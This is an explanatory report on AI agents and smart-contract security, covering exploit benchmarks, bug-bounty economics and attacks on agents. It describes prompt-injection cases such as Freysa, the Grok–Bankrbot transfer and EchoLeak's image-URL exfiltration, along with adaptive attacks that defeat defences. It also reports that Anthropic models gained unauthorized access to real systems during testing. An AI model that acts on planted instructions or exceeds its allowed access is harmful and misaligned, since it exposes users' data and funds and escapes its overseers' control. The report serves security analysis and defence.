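A language model can read code and infer what the developers probably intended, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of flaw. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test developed in a project with Anthropic that contains 405 contracts attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to find a flaw and take money from a simulated copy of the blockchain. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together succeeded on 207 of the contracts.

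Some of those models may have read about the thefts during training, so the researchers also looked separately at later thefts. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that thieves robbed after its training data ended. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from an updated version of the test with 12 newer thefts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model.

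Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount stolen has recently doubled every 0.7 months, measured by model release date. That growth can't last long, because one model has already completely solved the test. Dollar totals also depend on a few contracts that hold large sums. In the December study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money taken from the newer cases.

An agent's results depend as much on the test's set-up as on the model. SCONE-bench gives each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency, along with the contract's source code and balances. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) made agents fetch the data and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. On 22 real incidents from after mid-February 2026, the best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts at a complete theft made a profit. The models were about as old as those in the December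 study, so the extra help in SCONE-bench probably explains much of the difference. A real thief could supply some of that help, so the lack of profitable thefts understates the risk.

### AI agents as auditors

An agent auditing a contract has to find as many flaws as possible, while a thief needs only one. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests finding, repairing and exploiting flaws separately. The best scores at launch were 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives 71.0% as the best score for exploiting them, up from 33.3% for a model released about six months earlier. OpenAI suggests that exploiting is easier because the goal is explicit and the agent can keep trying until it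 has drained the funds. Agents searching for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one.

These scores have two weaknesses. Most of the flaws came from published contest reports that the models may have seen in training. OpenZeppelin (2026) checked the newest part of the collection and found at least four "high severity" flaws that an attacker could not exploit. One was a supposed reentrancy flaw in a contract that still deducted every withdrawal.

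*CyberChainBench* (2026), a larger test with 541 real cases, shows a similar imbalance. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 42.3% for exploiting flaws, but 22.6% for repairing them in the easy cases and 11.1% in the hard ones.

Dedaub's test is newer and closer to an auditor's real work. The firm gave agents the code from eight old audits without the reports, first in June 2026 and again a few months later. On the six audits of Solidity code, the typical agent found 23% of the serious flaws in June and 45% in the later run. With a single short prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each did better than the elaborate systems Dedaub had tested in June, at a cost of $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code.

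The table gives the combined results of all the agents on all eight audits.

| Severity | Flaws in Dedaub's reports | Of these, found by at least one agent | Flaws the agents found and the auditors had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 16 |

Mansouri, whose firm sells audits, concludes that agents can't yet replace auditors. The last column also gives a rough idea of how much the auditors missed, which is usually hard to measure. Of the flaws the agents found, the auditors had already found 17 of the 19 rated critical or high (89%) and 15 of the 29 rated medium (52%). If the agents' findings are typical, the audits caught most of the worst flaws but only about half of the medium ones. The true shares are probably lower, because flaws that are easy for an agent to find are often easy for a person too, and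 because Dedaub reviewed only each agent's ten most severe findings per audit. The sample is also small, and the auditors did this work before they used AI.

Running several agents helps less than it would if each agent's misses were independent of the others'. In that case, three reviewers who each found 45% of the flaws would together find 83%. Dedaub tried more than three set-ups on the Solidity code, and together they found 73%, so the agents must often miss the same flaws. Those flaws tend to involve business logic, accounting or the protocol's specification, where the older tools also failed.

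### Does cheap searching favour attackers?

Cheaper searching makes more contracts worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) puts the economics in a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

When attacks are expensive, only rich or numerous victims are worth targeting. To measure how far the cost had fallen, Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on simulated copies of 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws, for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, for a profit of $218. If the cost halved and nothing else changed, the profit would be $1,956, about nine times as much.

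Those two cases suggest that losses will be worst where developers can't be reached or don't respond. The researchers found no way to contact one contract's developer, and a real attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. The other contract's developers never replied, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money.

A developer can run the same search on a new contract for about the same price and has some advantages over a thief. The developer knows what the code is supposed to do, can search before any money is at stake, and pays to examine one contract instead of thousands. Auditors can also use agents to build analysis tools. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits spent six months doing this for Miden, a new system that had almost no such tools. The tools exposed a flaw that would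 have let an attacker forge signatures and steal from account holders, and the work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs.

These advantages disappear once a contract is on the blockchain and its developers have stopped maintaining it. Nobody is left to run the search, and many old contracts cannot be patched. Cheap searching therefore probably helps defenders when code is new and attackers when it is old. Thefts in the first half of 2026 fit this pattern. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* says that attackers used AI to scan obsolete contracts in bulk, and counts 33 thefts from outdated tokens and contracts on BNB Chain, with losses of between $10,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars each.

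### Contracts with unpublished source code

Every contract's compiled instructions are public, but developers don't have to publish the human-readable source code, and some treat withholding it as a form of protection. In June 2026 Chainalysis reported that attackers had taken $36.7 million in four thefts from contracts with unpublished source code. Coinlive puts the largest loss, at Truebit, at $26.2 million. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists the others as $5.9 million at Trusted Volumes, $3.2 million at Aperture Finance and $1.4 million at Ekubo.

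A skilled person once needed days to work out what a single contract's compiled instructions do. Chainalysis says better software and AI can now do part of this work across many contracts. The attacker who robbed Truebit had carried out a smaller theft days earlier, which suggests a systematic search.

The evidence that AI made these thefts possible is weaker. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and a systematic search doesn't require a language model. In the May tests by Cheng and colleagues, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited Truebit's contract. If the thief used an earlier Claude model, a person probably did much of the work.

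Chainalysis's advice to publish the source is still sound. Publishing makes an attacker's work easier, but an attacker who expects to make millions has good reason to reconstruct unpublished code anyway. Outside reviewers who might have reported the flaw have much less reason to make that effort, especially as bug bounties often don't cover unpublished code.

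## What have bug bounties achieved?

Bug bounties have produced reports of more than a thousand critical flaws in live blockchain software, for far less money than thieves take when they find such flaws first. They are weakest when a contract holds so much money that stealing it pays better than reporting the flaw. In 2026 they also face a new problem, because AI can find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them.

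### Reporting or stealing

Someone who finds a flaw in a contract can report it for a reward or use it to steal. Stealing is risky because investigators may identify the thief, and exchanges may refuse money that anyone can trace on a public blockchain. If *V* is the amount a thief could take, *p* the chance of getting away with it and *C* the cost of getting caught, theft is worth on average

*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

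Suppose a contract holds $10 million, someone who finds a bug in it has a 20% chance of stealing the money and getting away with it, and getting caught would be as bad as losing $2 million. Theft is then worth $400,000 on average, so a $1 million bounty is the better choice. If the chance of success rises to 30%, theft is worth $1.6 million and the same bounty is too small to deter it. Many people who find bugs would never steal, but the reward still has to pay for their time, including searches that find nothing.

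A fixed reward becomes less adequate as deposits grow, so a protocol may instead offer a share of the funds at risk, such as 10%. Even that can be less than theft is worth. If the contract above held $100 million, the reward would be $10 million, but theft would be worth $18.4 million because the cost of getting caught would stay the same. Protocols usually cap the reward as well, since the deposits belong to users and the protocol may not have $10 million of its own.

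### The Hydra design

*Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for a small reward to compete with a large theft. Developers write the same contract several times, independently and preferably in different programming languages. A front contract holds the money and passes each request to every version. The request goes ahead only if all the versions return the same result. Otherwise, the front contract cancels it, automatically pays a bounty to whoever sent it, and shuts down so that users can get their money back.

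A bug in only one version therefore earns a reward but can't be used to steal. The finder could keep it secret and look for a bug that affects every version in the same way, but would lose the reward if somebody else reported first. According to the paper's model, reporting pays better when

bounty > balance / (*α* × *gap* + 1).

Here *α* is the honest searchers' combined speed at finding bugs divided by the thief's speed. The gap is how many times more often a bug affects at least one version than affects all of them identically. Using data from a NASA experiment with ordinary software, the researchers estimated an average gap of 4,400 for three versions. If *α* is 1, a contract holding $10 million would need a bounty of about $2,300 with that gap, or about $132,000 with a gap of 75.

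Another problem is that others can see a bounty claim before it takes effect. A thief could keep a bug secret, watch for someone else's claim and pay a higher transaction fee to get in first, so the thief would lose nothing by waiting. The researchers' solution is to disguise the claim as an ordinary payment until it is too late for anyone to get ahead of it.

Three of the researchers each wrote their own version of a token contract and a betting game. They found several bugs in every version but none that affected all three. This result is encouraging, but they did not measure how often independently written contracts share bugs in general. Versions written from one specification would also share its mistakes, so the design would not have stopped the thefts from Mango or Beanstalk. The design also has to shut down whenever the versions disagree, which may be acceptable for a simple token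 but would be very disruptive for a large lending protocol that other services depend on.

### Wormhole and the wider record

Wormhole carries messages and assets between blockchains. It lost about $323 million to a thief in February 2022 and opened a bounty programme shortly afterward, according to The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout* (2022). On 24 February a researcher using the name satya0x reported another flaw. Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review* says Wormhole fixed it the same day and no user lost money.

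An earlier fix to Wormhole's contract had accidentally undone a setup step, which could have let an attacker lock up the contract's assets permanently. PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted* puts those assets at $736 million. Wormhole paid satya0x $10 million, about 1.4% of that sum. An attacker couldn't have taken the locked money and could have hoped for a ransom at best, so $10 million was probably a better offer than the percentage suggests. The programme's page, Immunefi's *Wormhole* (2022), listed a maximum reward of only $1 million when last updated in November 2026.

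Most awards are far smaller. Immunefi runs the leading bounty platform for blockchain software, and its programmes paid $107.3 million for critical flaws between January 2021 and February 2026. The average award was $114,355, but the median was $20,000. Wormhole's award made up 9% of the total. The Block broke down the platform's first $100.2 million by severity.

| Severity | Awards | Total paid | Average award |
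|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 641 | $88.3 million | $138,000 |
| High | 559 | $7.5 million | $13,300 |
| Medium | 723 | $3.3 million | $4,600 |

The median theft in 2024 and 2025 was $2.2 million, or 110 times the median bounty of $20,000. At these amounts, bounties for critical flaws pay for themselves if more than one in 110 of the reported flaws would otherwise have led to a typical theft. This leaves out the cost of running a programme, but bounties still look like very good value. Immunefi also argues that bounties are a bargain, but it exaggerates the difference by comparing the median bounty with the average theft, which is about $25 million.

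It is harder to tell how many thefts bounties have prevented. Immunefi estimates that researchers have reported about 1,238 critical flaws through all the bounty platforms, while attackers have exploited about 320. Nobody knows how many of the reported flaws a thief would have found, so we can't use these figures to calculate how many thefts bounties prevented. They do show that serious flaws often survive until after release. Of the programmes that had been open for at least five years, 93.9% had paid for at least one critical flaw.

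### Unpaid and downgraded reports

A finder usually has to reveal a flaw before getting paid, and the protocol then decides what the flaw is worth. Breidenbach and colleagues note that fear of not getting paid discourages reporting. They cite a 2016 case in which researchers claimed that Wickr, a messaging company, had fixed the flaws they had found but had not paid them.

A protocol can also pay less by giving the flaw a lower severity rating. Wormhole offers $100,000 to $1 million for a critical flaw and $10,000 to $100,000 for a high-severity one, so lowering the rating by one level can cut the reward by 90%. The lower rating may be right, since even experts disagree about severity, but the finder has little power to dispute it after disclosing the flaw. Immunefi's reports cover only confirmed and paid flaws, so they don't show how often this happens.

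These disputes can make stealing more attractive than reporting. If the finder of the $10 million flaw expects only a one-in-three chance of getting the promised $1 million, reporting is worth about $333,000, less than the $400,000 from theft.

### Paying the thief afterward

After a theft, many protocols offer to let the thief keep part of the money, often 10%, if they return the rest. Poly Network, another service connecting blockchains, made the idea famous in August 2021 after an attacker took more than $610 million. It offered the attacker $500,000 and addressed them as "Mr. White Hat", a term for a hacker who finds flaws so they can be fixed. The attacker returned nearly all the money within about two weeks, apart from some tokens that their issuer had frozen. The offer was less than 0.1% of the theft, so it probably mattered less than the difficulty of spending such a famous sum.

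A similar offer failed in November 2026. An attacker used stolen pieces of signing keys to take about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a service that swaps coins between blockchains (Chainflip, *Incident Report*, 2026). Stone's *Chainflip Hack* (2026) reports that Chainflip offered 10% for the return of the rest and that the deadline passed two days later with no return announced. The offer was not very attractive by then, because the attacker had put 2,909 ether, worth nearly $5 million, into Tornado Cash before anyone on Chainflip's team raised the alarm. Accepting would have meant giving up that money for a reward of about $1.3 million.

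Offers like these give the next person who finds a flaw a reason to steal first and negotiate later. GMX's attacker kept 10% of about $42 million, or roughly $4 million, which is more than many bounty programmes would pay for a report. In September 2026, people calling themselves white hats withdrew 4,000 bitcoin from Liquid, a trading network, and then negotiated its return. They kept about 15%, or $47 million, according to *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026). That equals 44% of what Immunefi's programmes paid for critical flaws in five years.

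The argument for negotiating is that the money belongs to users, and a protocol that refuses may recover none of it. Refusing would discourage future thieves only if most other protocols also refused, while the protocol's own users would bear the loss. This justifies making an offer after a theft but doesn't answer the objection about incentives. Protocols can address that objection by paying at least as much for a bug report as they would let a thief keep.

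### Safe harbour agreements

Friendly hackers sometimes rescue money during an attack by using the same flaw to take it first, as some did at Curve in 2023. They risk prosecution because a rescue looks like a theft until they return the money. The Security Alliance, a group of blockchain security specialists, spent two years developing a safe harbour agreement that lets protocols authorize such rescues in advance. By 2025, the agreement covered more than $16 billion in assets, and its adopters included the exchanges Uniswap, PancakeSwap and Balancer.

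Rescuers may act only during an attack, and only on assets the protocol has listed. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* explains that anyone with enough time to build their own attack has enough time to call the alliance's emergency line instead. Rescuers must contact the protocol within six hours of securing the money. They then have 72 hours to send it to an address the protocol has chosen, according to *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, a proposal from ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses. In return, the protocol gives up its right to take legal action and pays a reward. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Lawyers* recommends 10% of the rescued funds, up to $1 million. Lido, which earns returns on customers' ether, has adopted the agreement with a $2 million cap and requires rescuers to return everything before it pays them.

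A rescuer who fails gets no reward and no legal protection. *Whitehat Safe Harbor* explains that a protocol could not tell an incompetent rescuer from a malicious one. The rule stops thieves from claiming protection as failed rescuers, but it may put off honest people who aren't sure a rescue will work. Even successful rescuers could still be prosecuted, because a private contract can't stop the state from bringing charges. The agreement becomes part of the terms of service on a protocol's website, so that users accept it too, but the lawyers Pettigrove and Bacina say only that it reduces the risk of criminal prosecution.

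The Security Alliance was short of money in November 2026, according to *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026).

### Reports that arrive faster than repairs

AI has made it easy to search for flaws, but somebody still has to check each report. Suppose a bounty team can check 20 reports a week and AI raises the number it receives from 10 to 100. The backlog then grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks, a new report waits 40 weeks to be checked, and an attacker with the same tools may find the flaw in the meantime.

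Ordinary software already has this problem. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its most capable models so they can find and fix flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November 2026, the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 appeared in its public ledger. After removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, Garrity counted 5,276 flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 and received reports of another 4,866. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the project had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

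The ledger understates the project's usefulness. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws.

But many reports are wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from the project. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed flaws of low severity. Anthropic says its own staff cannot check findings fast enough either. In October it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

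Software that connects AI agents to their tools also has a backlog of flaws to fix. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The company Alt Security reported them privately, and many were still unfixed in late November.

Contract bounties are in a better position because much of the checking can be automated. A finder can demonstrate a theft on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and the protocol's team can run it to see whether the money moves. Wormhole's programme already requires proof that an attack works. Confirmed reports were rising in July 2026, when Immunefi paid researchers $2.32 million, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). So at least some of the extra reports describe real flaws.

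A programme could also ask for a small deposit with each report and return it if the report is genuine. Breidenbach and colleagues calculated that, in their design, a $278 deposit would be enough to stop people from abusing claims on a $100,000 bounty. A similar deposit would make it expensive to submit thousands of unchecked AI findings, but honest finders would also have to worry about losing it to a protocol that doesn't pay.

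## How have AI agents been attacked, and how often do attacks succeed?

Strangers have taken money from AI agents by sending them text, and researchers have shown that a single email could make an office assistant leak its user's files. Any one attempt usually fails. In a large public contest in 2025, about 3% of attempts succeeded, but participants could keep trying, and they eventually got every model to break its rules in every scenario.

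### Freysa

Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a pool of money in a public game in November 2024. According to The Decoder, it had instructions never to give the money away, and anyone who talked it into doing so would win the pool. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, with 70% of the fees going into the pool. The 482nd message won $47,316.

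Freysa, an AI agent, could read whatever players wrote and approve transfers from a prize pool. The winner persuaded it that the function for paying money out was for accepting money, then offered a donation. Freysa called the function to accept the donation and gave away the pool. The attack changed how the model interpreted the function but left the function's code unchanged. This can't happen inside a smart contract, because describing a function differently doesn't affect when the contract runs it.

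The system had no check outside the model that would refuse outgoing transfers. The designers left it out because somebody had to be able to win, but a real treasury with the same design would have only the model's judgement to protect it.

Freysa charged a fee for each message, which made it unusually expensive to attack. Most agents that read email or web pages charge strangers nothing. By the published formula, the winning message cost about $420 and all 482 messages together cost about $53,000. That was more than the prize, so the players lost money as a group, although one of them emptied the pool.

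### Grok and Bankrbot

Grok is a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot makes cryptocurrency payments when users ask for them in posts. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet associated with Grok to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

Bankr, the service behind the bot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The attacker reportedly hid a payment instruction in Morse code and had Grok translate it. Grok's public reply contained the instruction in plain English, addressed to Bankrbot, and Bankrbot carried it out. The original post has disappeared, so this description relies on other posts and the transaction record.

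Grok could read and reply to public posts, but it had no payment function of its own. Bankrbot could move money and acted on commands in public text. Both were working as usual, and the theft was possible because Bankrbot treated Grok's output as a command. The command did come from Grok's account, but the attacker had chosen what it said, so checking the source would have helped as little as it would have at Mango.

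An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of chain, but the developers did not carry that block over when they rewrote the agent. Vyper's developers similarly removed their shared lock by accident while fixing something else. Bankr also offered optional limits, including a list of approved recipients and a setting that turns off payments requested in X replies, but apparently nobody had applied them to Grok's wallet. A limit on the size of each payment could also have reduced the loss.

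Accounts differ on how the wallet got such broad permissions. CryptoSlate's review indicates that a membership token in the wallet had expanded what it could transfer, and that the attacker identified this token beforehand. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker reportedly sent the token to the wallet. If that is right, a stranger could increase the wallet's permissions by sending it a token, which would be a serious flaw in any payment system, with or without a language model.

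Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the token's community. Because the payment could not be reversed, recovering the money depended on negotiation.

### EchoLeak

An agent can do serious harm without a wallet. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and the files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this information by sending an employee an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed it in May, a month before the researchers published their findings, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

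An attacker could steal confidential information by emailing instructions to an employee who used Copilot. The employee did not have to click anything. When they later asked Copilot a question about their work, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with other material and follow the instructions. Copilot couldn't send email, but it could include an image in its answer, and the employee's app loaded images automatically. Copilot wrote confidential information into the image's address, so the app sent it to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

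Microsoft had a filter to detect prompt injections, another to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the app could load images. The researchers got past all three. For example, the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites on request, which in effect let the app load images from any site.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the underlying problem a "lethal trifecta", in which one system can access private data, read text from strangers and send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak. Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside email from internal documents, though Copilot might then ignore mail that the user needs.

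Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a deployed AI product. This slightly overstates the case, since only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, and Willison had already seen related attacks in a dozen products. EchoLeak was worse than those because the victim didn't have to click anything.

### The Binance theft

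Attackers took about $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, after a campaign that began in June. It was the largest theft involving an AI tool, but it may not have used prompt injection. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the company's investigation.

In June, an engineer who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance detected it and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

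They next targeted an engineer who was looking for a new job. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company offered the engineer an interview in September. The process included a video call with the company's "chief executive". The interviewers then had the engineer download a coding test containing malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

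On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. They took almost $400 million in the first transfers, then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, then other assets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, said there was no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attackers didn't need to copy the keys if they could make the signing service use them.

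Binance said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the attackers' access during the theft. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted. US agencies blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied any role.

Most of the attackers' methods were familiar. Greig notes that the tactics resemble those used in dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years, and the thefts from Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO also began with deceiving people.

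The AI tool's importance is harder to judge. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but the published accounts don't explain what the tool did, what it could reach or how the attackers used it. They may have altered the tool, given it instructions or used permissions the engineer already had. Each possibility would mean that a different limit was missing. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. Binance has hired a security company to check its findings.

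### How often do attacks succeed in tests?

Incidents like these rarely give a success rate, because failed attempts usually go unrecorded. Freysa is an exception, with one success in 482 messages, or about 0.2%. For other agents, the best evidence comes from experiments.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 language models acting as agents in 44 scenarios, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records. The tools were simulated, so the attacks caused no real harm. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and could see immediately whether an attack had worked. Automated judges ruled on each attack first, and human experts heard appeals.

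The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The researchers report a success rate of 12.7% because they counted sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. The table shows their success rates for direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent as its user, and indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads.

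| What the attacker made the agent do | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a goal that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | not reported |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks worked nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action. The comparison isn't exact, because participants chose which methods to use and where. But the large gap is worrying for agents, which spend much of their time reading other people's text.

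The models are from spring 2025, and companies have since released several generations of replacements that may well be much harder to attack, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. But Zou and colleagues found that a model's size and general ability were poor guides to its resistance. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but was not proportionally more resistant. Giving models more time to reason didn't consistently help either. Developers therefore have to test a new model to know whether it resists injection.

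### What happens when attackers can retry?

A rate per attempt understates the risk to an agent that faces many attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The first row of the table uses the contest's average rate per attempt, and the other rows show how much a more resistant model would help.

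| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If attempts are free and nobody notices them, an attacker can offset a drop in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% by sending ten times as many messages.

Real attempts are not fully independent. An agent that ignores a message once will often ignore it again, so repeating the same message helps less than the table suggests. In the extreme case, an average rate of 1% could come from one agent in a hundred that always obeys and 99 that never do, and retrying against those 99 would achieve nothing. But attackers can also do better than the table suggests by learning from each failure and changing their wording. Owners can block a sender after a few suspicious messages, but this doesn't help much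 when the attacker can switch to another account or web page.

If an attacker sends one message to each of 100,000 agents and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of victims is 1,000, even if the attempts aren't independent.

Zou and colleagues also tested repeated attempts, using 4,700 attacks selected from the contest on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attempt, and most came close to 100% after ten. If attempts are independent, a model that breaks its rules 20% of the time on one attempt would reach 89% after ten, so retrying worked about as well as independence predicts.

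These rates are much higher than the contest's because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model. They estimate how often an attacker who starts with a good collection of attacks would succeed. That starting point is realistic, since successful attacks often work on other models too. The collection was effective even against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. With only small changes, one attack succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

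### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Many researchers have proposed defences for models, often reporting that almost no attacks succeed against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. Most of the original tests had used a fixed set of old attacks or an automated method that was not tailored to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

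Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the request after any untrusted text. In a standard test of agents with tools, the old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An automated search that revised its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, so the earlier low rate was mostly due to weak attacks.

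In a contest, more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on image-recognition systems, where simple algorithms beat defences far more effectively than any person could. With language models, expert humans routinely outperform automated methods, so a company that runs only automated tests may miss attacks that a patient person would find.

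Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with such training, including the kind that worked well against memory injection in the ElizaOS researchers' tests.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how much work it would take, so ordinary attackers may succeed less often than the reported rates above 90%. The tests deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some methods required full access to the model's internal numbers. Whether a defence can be beaten at all is the right standard for an agent that guards a lot of money, since the people who robbed Drift and Binance spent months preparing. For an agent that only suggests recipes, a defence that makes attacks harder may be good enough.

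### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm without being attacked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

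Contracts can do harm without an attacker too. Borrowers on Moonwell lost their collateral because of a faulty oracle that nobody had tampered with. But when a required condition isn't met, the transaction fails, and the contract can't look for another way to get the same result. Agents can, which is partly why they're useful, but it also makes them dangerous when the obstacle was put there deliberately.

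Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table, and the restaurant's website requires a membership number. The agent might find another page that accepts bookings from the public, which is what the user would want, or it might invent a membership number. Both get around the obstacle, but only the first is acceptable, and the agent has to work that out, possibly without a written rule.

Anthropic has since added a classifier, a program that looks for signs that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests. In those where its own software isolated the model, it found no case of a model breaking through to off-limits outside systems. It did find set-up mistakes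 that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Engineers can correct such mistakes once they know about them, but the classifier is less certain protection because it may fail to recognize a bad action.

Making a model resist injection would not prevent these accidents, and tests that count only successful injections don't measure them. The number of accidents grows with use. If one task in 100,000 led to a harmful action that nobody intended, a company whose agents carried out 10 million tasks a month would have about 100 such accidents in that time.

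## What can be proved about a contract, and what about an agent?

Formal verification can show that a contract obeys a stated rule whatever its callers do. The proof covers only that rule, and it holds only if its assumptions are true. Balancer, an exchange, had formally verified one of the pool contracts from which thieves took more than $100 million. The proof didn't prevent the theft because nobody had stated the rule the thieves broke. Nobody can yet write most of the important rules for an AI agent in a form that a proof could use.

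### A vault and one invariant

Suppose a vault holds ether for its customers and records a balance for each of them. The developers want it to be able to pay everyone, so they choose the invariant that recorded balances never exceed assets held. If *A* is the ether in the vault and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the balances, the rule is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *A*.

A tester might deposit 10 ether, withdraw 4 and check that the rule still holds. That tests one sequence of actions, but customers could try any number of others. *Inductive Properties*, from the verification software company Certora, explains how a proof covers them all by induction. The software first checks the rule for a new vault, which holds nothing and owes nothing. It then assumes the rule holds in some unspecified state, runs each function once and checks that the rule still holds afterward.

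| Function | Change in recorded total | Change in ether held |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit *x* | + *x* | + *x* |
| Withdraw *x*, if the customer's balance is at least *x* | − *x* | − *x* |
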